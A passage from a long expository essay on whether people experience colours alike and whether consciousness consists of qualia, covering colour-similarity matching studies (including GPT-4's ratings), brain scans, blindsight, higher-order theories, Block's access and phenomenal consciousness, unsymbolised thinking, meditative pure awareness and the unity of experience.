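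After the matching, they put the colour names back and counted how often the method had paired a colour with itself. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Correct colour ranked first | Correct colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Two colour-typical groups | 51% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 95% |
| One group of each kind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

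The method could not have succeeded within the colour-typical groups if colours were arranged as evenly as the corners of a square, because exchanging red and green throughout would have fitted about as well as leaving them alone. The older method would have missed the mismatch between the colour-typical and colour-blind groups. In one such comparison, the two tables had a correlation of 0.66, which suggests a fair likeness. But reddish and greenish colours lay close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the colour-typical group, and this seems to have been enough to prevent a match.

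These results concern groups, so a person with unusual colour experiences would not show up in the average of 128 people. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. When University of Tokyo (2025) announced the study, it said that the question of whether we see colours the same way cannot be answered at present. Infobae reports that Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the study's senior researchers, has since described people whose colour experience falls between the main groups.

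It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues gave a similar task to children and adults, and found similar patterns at all ages, with small changes with age. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) presents their study as a new way to investigate conscious experience in young children. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reproduced the changes by adding errors to adults' ratings, including random answers for 20 per cent of a simulated three-year-old's ratings and 5 per cent of a twelve-year-old's. On a four-point scale, errors tend to push low ratings up, so careless answers can look like a difference in how children see red and blue.

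Bosten and Franklin also object that models of basic colour signals already predict such ratings well. A change anywhere from the cones upward could alter the ratings, so they don't isolate qualia. A structuralist can reply that cone signals also help determine what people experience, as the olo experiment suggests, so a pattern that can be traced back to the eye may still be part of experience.

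### The same colour in different brains

Brain scans offer evidence that does not depend on what people say about colour. In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity across the visual areas of 15 people looking at shades of red, green and yellow. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they could use these recordings as benchmarks to predict which colour a person was seeing from that person's brain activity alone. Responses to a given colour appear to vary little between people. Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?* reports that Jenny Bosten, who was not involved, told Nature that the finding that brain cells are biased towards certain colours surprised her.

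Bartels says the finding cannot show how it feels to see red. It still matters to someone who thinks, as Block does, that experiences depend on the physical state of the brain. The scans give some evidence that real people's brains don't differ in the way Block imagined for Ann and Ben, at least on the coarse scale that a scanner can detect. A dualist can use the same evidence only by also assuming that the laws connecting brains with feelings are the same for everyone.

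People with similar brains sometimes see different colours in the same picture. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. According to Bartels, this happens because the brain estimates the light falling on an object, and people's estimates can differ. The example supports Kawakita and colleagues' decision not to assume that the same picture gives everyone the same experience.

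In another study from 2025, T. Hirao and colleagues scanned 35 people while they looked at nine colours, and found that their brain activity was similar but not identical from person to person. Superinteressante's *Cientistas conseguem medir o "qualia" no cérebro* claims that this difference between people *is* the quale. That can't be right as it stands, because two people's brains could differ in shape or blood supply even if they saw the same colour, and if their patterns were identical, nobody would conclude that neither of them saw anything.

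### Colour knowledge without colour vision

People who have never seen can know a good deal about how colours are related. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from early life to judge the similarity of colours by name, and their answers roughly matched the colour circle. Later studies have found the same, though with more variation than among sighted people. Blind people can learn that orange is close to red by talking with sighted people and reading the same books.

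Shepard and Lynn Cooper found something similar in people with red-green colour blindness. These people judged reds and greens to be similar when they compared actual patches, but when they compared only the names, some of them placed red and green far apart, as people with typical vision do, because they had learned about a difference they could barely see.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's language models, which are trained on far more text than any person could read, to rate the similarity of sensations in six domains, including colour, pitch and taste. The ratings reproduced both the colour circle and the pitch helix. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues applied their label-free method to two of these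 models, using the same 93 colours. GPT-4's ratings matched those of colour-typical people for 91.4 per cent of the colours. The figure for the older GPT-3.5 was 11.8 per cent, still well above chance.

The comparison with GPT-4 used ratings averaged over all 426 colour-typical volunteers, which removes much of the noise that remains in averages from smaller groups. So although the figure for GPT-4 is higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people, that doesn't mean the model resembles people more than they resemble one another.

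The models received each colour as a hex code, a string of characters that gives the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen, so the codes already carried some information about colour. But measuring the distance between those amounts does not reproduce the result, because it matched people for only 5.4 per cent of colours. A table based on LAB, a standard model of perceived colour, did no better. GPT-4's training may also have included pictures, which could have helped it, though Marjieh and colleagues found that adding vision to a model's training did not necessarily improve its answers about colour.

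Researchers have since gone beyond similarity. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* compares GPT-4 with American students on how strongly a colour goes with a concept. In *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, Savchuk (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people and a text-only model for the colour of the number three, of anger, and of the made-up word "gricker". She reports that direct perception, rather than language alone, may be key to reasoning about colour. Douglas Guilbeault, who studies colour metaphors, told AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that one would expect a language model to learn the link between anger and red, since it is common in the training text. Little has been written that links "gricker" to any colour.

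Networks trained on images also vary in how closely their arrangement of colours matches the brain's. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, compared several networks with brain scans of people who either reported on colours or just looked at them. Training on both images and text brought one network design closer to the brain's arrangement and moved another further from it.

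### Two ways to read the result

If reproducing the pattern of colour similarities were enough for having colour sensations, GPT-4 would have them, and so would many people who have been blind all their lives. The blind people are the stronger example because they can say that they have never seen a colour. Kawakita and colleagues accept the point about models, and treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, uses language models to argue against the stronger hypothesis that experiences with the same overall structure are identical. Allen attributes this hypothesis to the research, but Kawakita and colleagues do not claim it in the published study.

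A structuralist can answer that these ratings reveal the wrong structure, because what matters is how the sensations themselves are related. A blind person's knowledge about red and orange might be only a set of beliefs about colours, just as someone can know the distances between twenty French cities without having twenty things in her head at those distances from one another. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind volunteers show that the structure of a person's beliefs about colours can differ from the structure of that same person's colour sensations.

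This is a good reply, but it also weakens the evidence from sighted people, who know facts about colour too. Kawakita and colleagues admit that such knowledge may affect people's ratings. Using patches instead of names helps with human beings, but it doesn't settle the matter for machines, because a version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches also matched people well, though slightly less well than the version that received codes.

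The structuralist might instead claim only that if something has sensations, their structure fixes what they are like. Language models and blind people are no objection to this claim, because it leaves open who has sensations. But the structuralist would then need something other than structure to explain why there are any sensations at all.

### What the relations might leave out

Hendren and colleagues call this supposed remainder the "intrinsic residue", a phrase they take from the philosopher William Seager. People who believe in it can dispute even the smaller claim. Once Carla's four colours are unevenly spaced, nobody can exchange them unnoticed, but the whole set could still be replaced. Dan might have four qualities that Carla has never experienced, at exactly the same distances from one another.

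The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper difficulty in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view of physics. Suppose we number 93 coins, one for each colour, and assign to every pair of coins the distance between the corresponding colours. This relation among the coins has exactly the structure of human colour similarity, but nobody thinks a coin is a sensation of red. To exclude the coins, a structuralist has to say which relations count. The obvious candidate is resemblance in how things look to someone, but that takes for granted the looks that the structure was meant to explain.

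Structuralists can reply that the relation must have effects. The similarity between two reds leads people to confuse them and sort them together, whereas the number attached to two coins has no effects. This reply excludes the coins, but it brings structuralism close to functionalism. Integrated information theory instead holds that a quality's relations to other qualities follow from its own inner structure, though its proponents have yet to work out that structure for red.

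Some structuralists look for support in the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the other objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism, meaning except for differences that don't affect those relations. Tsuchiya and Hayato Saigo apply this to qualia, so that a shade of red's relations to every other experience would define it.

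The lemma supports less than it may seem to. Applied to distances, it amounts to little more than the fact that two different shades can't have the same distance to every shade. It also compares only objects within one category. To use it on Carla's red and Dan's red, we would need a single category containing both and the relations between them, and nobody knows how to measure those relations.

A more modest proposal, from Kawakita and colleagues, is to add comparisons across the senses, because more relations characterise an experience more uniquely. For example, a shade of red resembles some musical tones more than others. Adding these comparisons would make it harder to reshuffle someone's experiences unnoticed, but replacing all of them at once, including sounds and smells, would still preserve every relation.

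Suppose surgeons swapped Carla's experiences of red and green overnight. The next morning, tomatoes would look to her the way grass looked the day before. A structuralist can accept that something has changed, because the change is a relation between two of Carla's own experiences. No one ever makes such a comparison between her experiences and Dan's. Someone who thinks there is more to a sensation's quality than its relations will say that if two qualities differ when one person has them on successive days, they must differ just as much when two people have them on the same day. The structuralist can reply that sameness of quality is itself a relation among experiences, and that it may hold only where one mind has both.

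## Whether consciousness and sensation come apart

Consciousness must involve more than sensation if people can have sensations they don't feel, if they can be conscious of something that has no sensory quality, or if a collection of sensations isn't enough to make up one experience. Some of these possibilities are compatible with the broader view that consciousness consists of qualia, since a felt quality need not belong to one of the senses.

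### Colours that nobody notices seeing

An unfelt pain sounds like a contradiction. Even Freud, who thought the mind was in itself unconscious, denied that anyone could have unconscious feelings. The philosopher Tomáš Marvan describes an influential tradition in which sensory qualities are what distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception.

Rosenthal rejects this tradition in *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023). He thinks mental qualities are the properties of perceptual states that let people tell things apart, and that a state can have these qualities even when nobody is conscious of it. In some experiments, psychologists flash a colour and cover it so quickly with another image, called a mask, that people deny having seen the colour. They still guess it correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Liam Norman and colleagues found that an unseen stimulus also affected how people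 responded to the mask, provided that the two matched in surface colour rather than in reflected light.

Diana Raffman showed people pairs of colour patches that differed too little for them to notice, and asked them to adjust a disc to match each pair they judged identical. The disc settings increased roughly with the wavelengths of the patches, so her subjects were responding to differences that they sincerely denied seeing.

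One could object that unconscious discrimination requires only nerve activity, without any mental quality. Rosenthal replies that nerve activity alone could then produce discrimination in conscious perception too, leaving conscious qualities with no role. But an identity theorist can say that a felt quality *is* nerve activity of a certain strength or duration. The quality would then have a role in conscious perception, and weaker activity without it could still produce some unconscious discrimination.

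Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, uses just noticeable differences to specify mental qualities without mentioning consciousness. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if a person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were any more alike. An experimenter starts with one colour and moves outwards by the smallest steps the person can detect, building a map on which each mental quality is a location. One could also make such a map for the tomato-sorting machine, so Rosenthal has to explain what makes a state perceptual before he can say that its qualities are mental.

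### Aware of the wrong colour

If qualities can be unconscious, something else has to make them conscious. Rosenthal proposes a higher-order theory to explain this. A state that a person is entirely unaware of being in isn't conscious, so a conscious state must be one that the person is aware of. He thinks this awareness is a thought that one is in the state. The thought is rarely conscious itself, which is why people don't notice having it.

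Karen Neander and Levine asked what would happen if the thought were wrong, so that someone had the mental quality of red but was aware of having the quality of green. If things look green to her, the red quality seems to do nothing, and if they look red, the awareness seems to do nothing. Rosenthal says that things look green to her, but that the red quality still affects how she reacts. He thinks such cases occur. John Grimes changed a prominent object in a picture from green to red while viewers' eyes were jumping between points, and 18 per cent of them missed the change. Rosenthal thinks the visual systems of those who missed it had registered red while they were still aware of green. They might instead have started to see red without noticing the change, although Rosenthal cites a replication in which people who missed a change often remained aware of the old content.

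The higher-order approach has more trouble explaining cases in which someone is aware of a sensation that doesn't exist. Block (2011) objected that a nonexistent sensation can't become conscious, and concluded that the approach was incoherent. He also accused Josh Weisberg of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge, but argued that the theory explains the sense of the phrase "what an experience is like" that matters.

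Lau and Brown argue in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* that there may be real cases of conscious experience without the matching sensory state. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, have vivid hallucinations of faces and patterns, and know that they are hallucinating. If seeing depends on that area, as Block has tended to think, these people have the experience without the sensory state that should underlie it. But the rest of their visual cortex may supply that state.

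In another example, experimenters showed people stronger patterns where they weren't attending and weaker ones where they were, so that people did equally well with both. The participants still reported seeing the unattended patterns more often and rated them as more visible. This suggests that how much the visual system picks up about something doesn't determine how vivid it looks, though vividness may still depend on features of the sensory state that the tests didn't measure.

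If Rosenthal is right, consciousness doesn't consist of what he calls mental qualities, because people can have those without being conscious of them. His theory is a weaker objection to the view that consciousness consists of qualia in the sense of *felt* qualities, because he also holds that nobody feels a quality without being aware of it. He and a believer in qualia could agree that all consciousness is felt, and disagree about whether a feeling has a component that can occur unfelt.

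### The man who walked into lamp-posts

GY lost nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. He reported losing all the vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet when experimenters showed him moving things on his blind side and made him guess their direction, in some conditions he was right nearly every time. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who studied similar abilities in a patient known as DB, named this "blindsight".

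Most researchers concluded that GY could respond to what was in front of him without being conscious of it. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that patients like GY do see consciously on the blind side, but that the experience is so poor and strange that they seldom report it. He relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how ready they are to say so.

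Suppose that a flash produces a signal in the brain with an average strength of 2, that an empty screen produces one with an average of 0, and that both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A very cautious patient says he saw something only when the signal exceeds 3.5, so he reports about 7 per cent of the flashes. Now the experimenter gives him two intervals, one with a flash and one without, and asks which had the flash. He only has to choose the stronger signal, so his caution no longer matters. His chance of being right is

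> Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92,

where d′ is the distance between the two averages and Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. One signal can thus lead to excellent guesses and almost constant denials, and the pattern doesn't reveal whether the patient felt anything on the trials he denied.

Phillips also points out that patients' denials depend on how researchers ask. A woman, GR, denied seeing anything when she could answer only yes or no. When she rated her experience on a four-step scale from "no experience" to "clear experience", she did better than chance only on trials where she reported at least a vague experience. GY compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background.

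Whatever GY has on his blind side seems to lack colour. He could tell red patches from blue ones 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared. Phillips draws on a suggestion by Iona Alexander and Alan Cowey that patients detect sudden events that stand out more or less strongly. GY may have guessed the colour from how strongly the patch's appearance stood out.

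Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients sometimes have experiences on the blind side, but doubt that these explain their accurate guesses. They cite an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he answered equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he wasn't generally more cautious there. But his bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

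Phillips can reply that GY applied a stricter standard to experiences that hardly seemed visual. Michel and Lau think Phillips would then be inventing a hidden experience to explain a difference in reports. They add that perception itself may have a threshold. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but this doesn't give anyone a faint experience of an elephant. A signal below such a threshold would produce no experience, however willing the person was to report one.

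Phillips makes a good case that someone's denial of an experience is weak evidence that they had none, while Persaud's experiment makes simple reluctance an unlikely explanation of GY's denials. It remains unclear what GY feels when he guesses well and reports nothing. The uncertainty is greater with animals, because they can't report what they see. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* describes mice that behave like blindsight patients after damage to the visual cortex and part of the thalamus.

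Blindsight is therefore weaker evidence against the view that consciousness consists of qualia than its fame suggests. GY has faint qualia and is faintly conscious if Phillips is right, and sometimes has neither if Michel and Lau are right. Only someone who already accepts Rosenthal's unconscious qualities will see this as a case of quality without consciousness. Blindsight matters more to the question about sensors, because if Michel and Lau are right, a living human brain can register a movement and guide an answer about it without any sensation of the movement.

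### Heat, temperature and two kinds of consciousness

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept because people use one word for several different things. He compares the resulting confusion to that of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who had a single word for heat and temperature. They could find one object hotter than another by one test and colder by a different test.

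Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what a state is like for the person who has it, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speaking and acting. He illustrates the difference with someone who is deep in conversation at noon and realises that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block thinks the person was hearing the drill all along, and so was phenomenally conscious of the noise before having full access to it. As an example of access without phenomenal consciousness, he imagines a blindsight patient who has learned to prompt himself, and so finds himself knowing that there is an X on his blind side. The patient can use the information freely, but there is nothing it is like for him to see the X. Block doesn't claim that such a patient exists.

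In experiments in 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They said they had seen all twelve but could name only three or four. But if a tone after the letters disappeared indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. This shows that they still had the information, but not that it was conscious. Block concludes that they had consciously seen more than they could report. Rosenthal thinks they were conscious of an array of letters but had registered most of the letters' identities unconsciously. He cites evidence that people take every item in such an array to be a letter or number even when a few are not.

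If "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness, the claim that it consists of qualia in the broad sense is close to true by definition, since both terms stand for what experience is like. If it means access consciousness, the claim looks false, because making information available is something a state can do rather than a quality it has. Haikonen combines both senses by defining consciousness as reportable perception with qualia. Block's distinction doesn't refute the view that consciousness consists of sensations, but it shows that defenders of this view must establish that everything phenomenal is sensory.

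### Listening to the news in French

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson challenges the view that consciousness consists of sensations. He describes Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. Both men hear much the same sounds, but only Jacques understands them. Strawson thinks this understanding is part of what the broadcast is like for Jacques, and that it belongs to thought rather than to any of the senses.

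Tye thinks that people feel only the inner voice, images and emotions that accompany understanding, not the understanding itself. He notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the inner voice often has its own stress and intonation. Jacques, who understands what he hears, may also picture the events and grow tense or bored, while Jack, who doesn't understand it, hears a blur of syllables.

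Terence Horgan and John Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" to make it harder to accept Tye's view that any feel a thought has is sensory. A person can take the sentence to be about going to see relatives or about having them to stay, while saying the same words in the same inner voice. The two readings seem to feel different. Tye can reply that a slight image or change of stress goes with each. That may be true, but if he insists that there must always be one, he is no longer relying on introspection. Tye himself says that images aren't essential to thought, giving the example of the thoughts involved in recognising something by sight. He concludes that such thoughts have no feel of their own, whereas Strawson would say they have a feel that isn't sensory.

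Susanna Siegel and Tim Bayne have defended a third view, that people hear meanings as well as sounds. On this view, Jacques's experience would be auditory, but its qualities would include more than pitch, loudness and timbre.

If Strawson is right, consciousness doesn't consist only of *sensory* qualia. It may still consist of qualia, because the feel of understanding would be one of them. Block counts thoughts and desires among the states that have qualia.

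### Thoughts without words or pictures

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies what people experience by giving them a beeper that sounds at random during the day, so that nobody chooses the examples to prove a point. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and he interviews them about it within 24 hours. In one sample, a woman called Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would be driving his car or his pickup truck. She was sure of the thought, and equally sure that no words or pictures had gone with it. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking.

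Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published results from 30 students in 2008. These were the most common kinds of experience:

| What the students reported | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Seeing something in imagination | 34% |
| Inner speech | 26% |
| Feelings, such as anger or joy | 26% |
| Unsymbolised thinking | 22% |
| Attention to a sensory quality for its own sake | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a sample could contain several kinds. Students also differed greatly, and some reported no unsymbolised thinking.

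The beeper gives people less time to forget an experience, but they still have to remember it. Abigail may have had faint inner speech that was gone before she looked for it. An interviewer who believes in unsymbolised thinking may also lead people to report it, although Hurlburt trains interviewers not to. Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with Hurlburt debating one woman's samples, doubts that people are reliable even about their current experience. Trained observers in Titchener's day had already disagreed about unsymbolised thoughts.

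Even if Abigail's report is accurate, a defender of the sensory view can reply that she knew what she was thinking, but the thought may not have felt like anything. The samples would then show access without sensory quality rather than a new kind of quale. They count more directly against Haikonen's claim that people who couldn't hear their inner speech would not know what they thought. Like Strawson's example, they don't settle whether consciousness consists of qualia.

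### Nothing but being awake

Some meditators say that all their thoughts and sensations can stop, leaving them simply aware. In 2021 Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger published a survey of this "pure awareness". They received 3,627 responses to an online questionnaire in five languages, and could use 1,403. Respondents rated an experience on 92 items, and the researchers looked for items whose ratings rose and fell together. They settled on twelve groups, which accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the ratings. One group concerned peace, bliss and silence, another a wakeful presence, and another sensing one's body and the space around it.

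The survey's respondents chose to take part, most meditated regularly, and 63 per cent answered in German, so they may not resemble meditators elsewhere. Many belonged to traditions such as Zen and Vipassana, whose teachings could have shaped what they expected to experience and how they described it. They were also describing the experience from memory, and someone who remembers no content may have forgotten it. The survey is useful evidence about how meditators describe pure awareness, but it can't establish that anyone has been conscious without sensations.

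If someone has been conscious without any sensations, the sensory view is false. This would not refute the broader view, because peace and wakefulness are also ways it can feel to be conscious. In a slightly similar case, some people with damage to their visual brain areas are aware of "something" in the blind field without the qualities of normal vision, according to *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*. That awareness may still feel different from being aware of nothing there. To refute the broader view, someone would have to be phenomenally conscious while there was nothing it was like to be them, which is a contradiction.

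### Three people and a fire

A woman sitting by a fire feels its warmth, sees its glow and hears it crackle. Now imagine three people, one of whom has only the warmth, another only the glow and the third only the crackle. All three sensations occur, but nobody experiences sitting by the fire. A list of sensations therefore leaves out whether anyone has them together. (James's twelve men, each with one word of a sentence, make the same point about thoughts.)

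Adding a feeling of togetherness to the woman's list would not join her sensations if that feeling is just one more sensation. A fourth person could have it alone, and something would still have to join it to the other three. A fifth sensation added to join them would have the same problem.

Barry Dainton avoids this by treating unity as a relation between experiences, which he calls co-consciousness. When two bricks lie side by side, the relation between them isn't a third brick. Likewise, the woman needs no further sensation to feel the warmth and the crackle together. Bayne and Chalmers say that two experiences are unified when there is something it is like to have both at once. Tye thinks the woman has a single experience that represents the warmth, the glow and the crackle, so there are no separate experiences to join.

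These replies make unity part of what experience is like, so they fit the view that consciousness consists of qualia, as long as that view includes how qualia are related. Otherwise the view fails, because the three people have every sensation on the list. The narrower sensory view has more trouble, since being felt together isn't a colour, a sound or a bodily feeling. Tye can reply that it is only a fact about what one sensory experience represents.

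Surgery for epilepsy may have broken this unity in real people. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If the word "key" appeared to the left of where a patient was looking, only the right half of the brain received it. Because the left half controlled speech, the patient typically denied seeing a word, but picked out a hidden key by touch with the left hand. Some philosophers conclude that such a patient has two streams of consciousness. Others think there is only one, and the operation divided only access consciousness, so the patient saw the word but couldn't say so.
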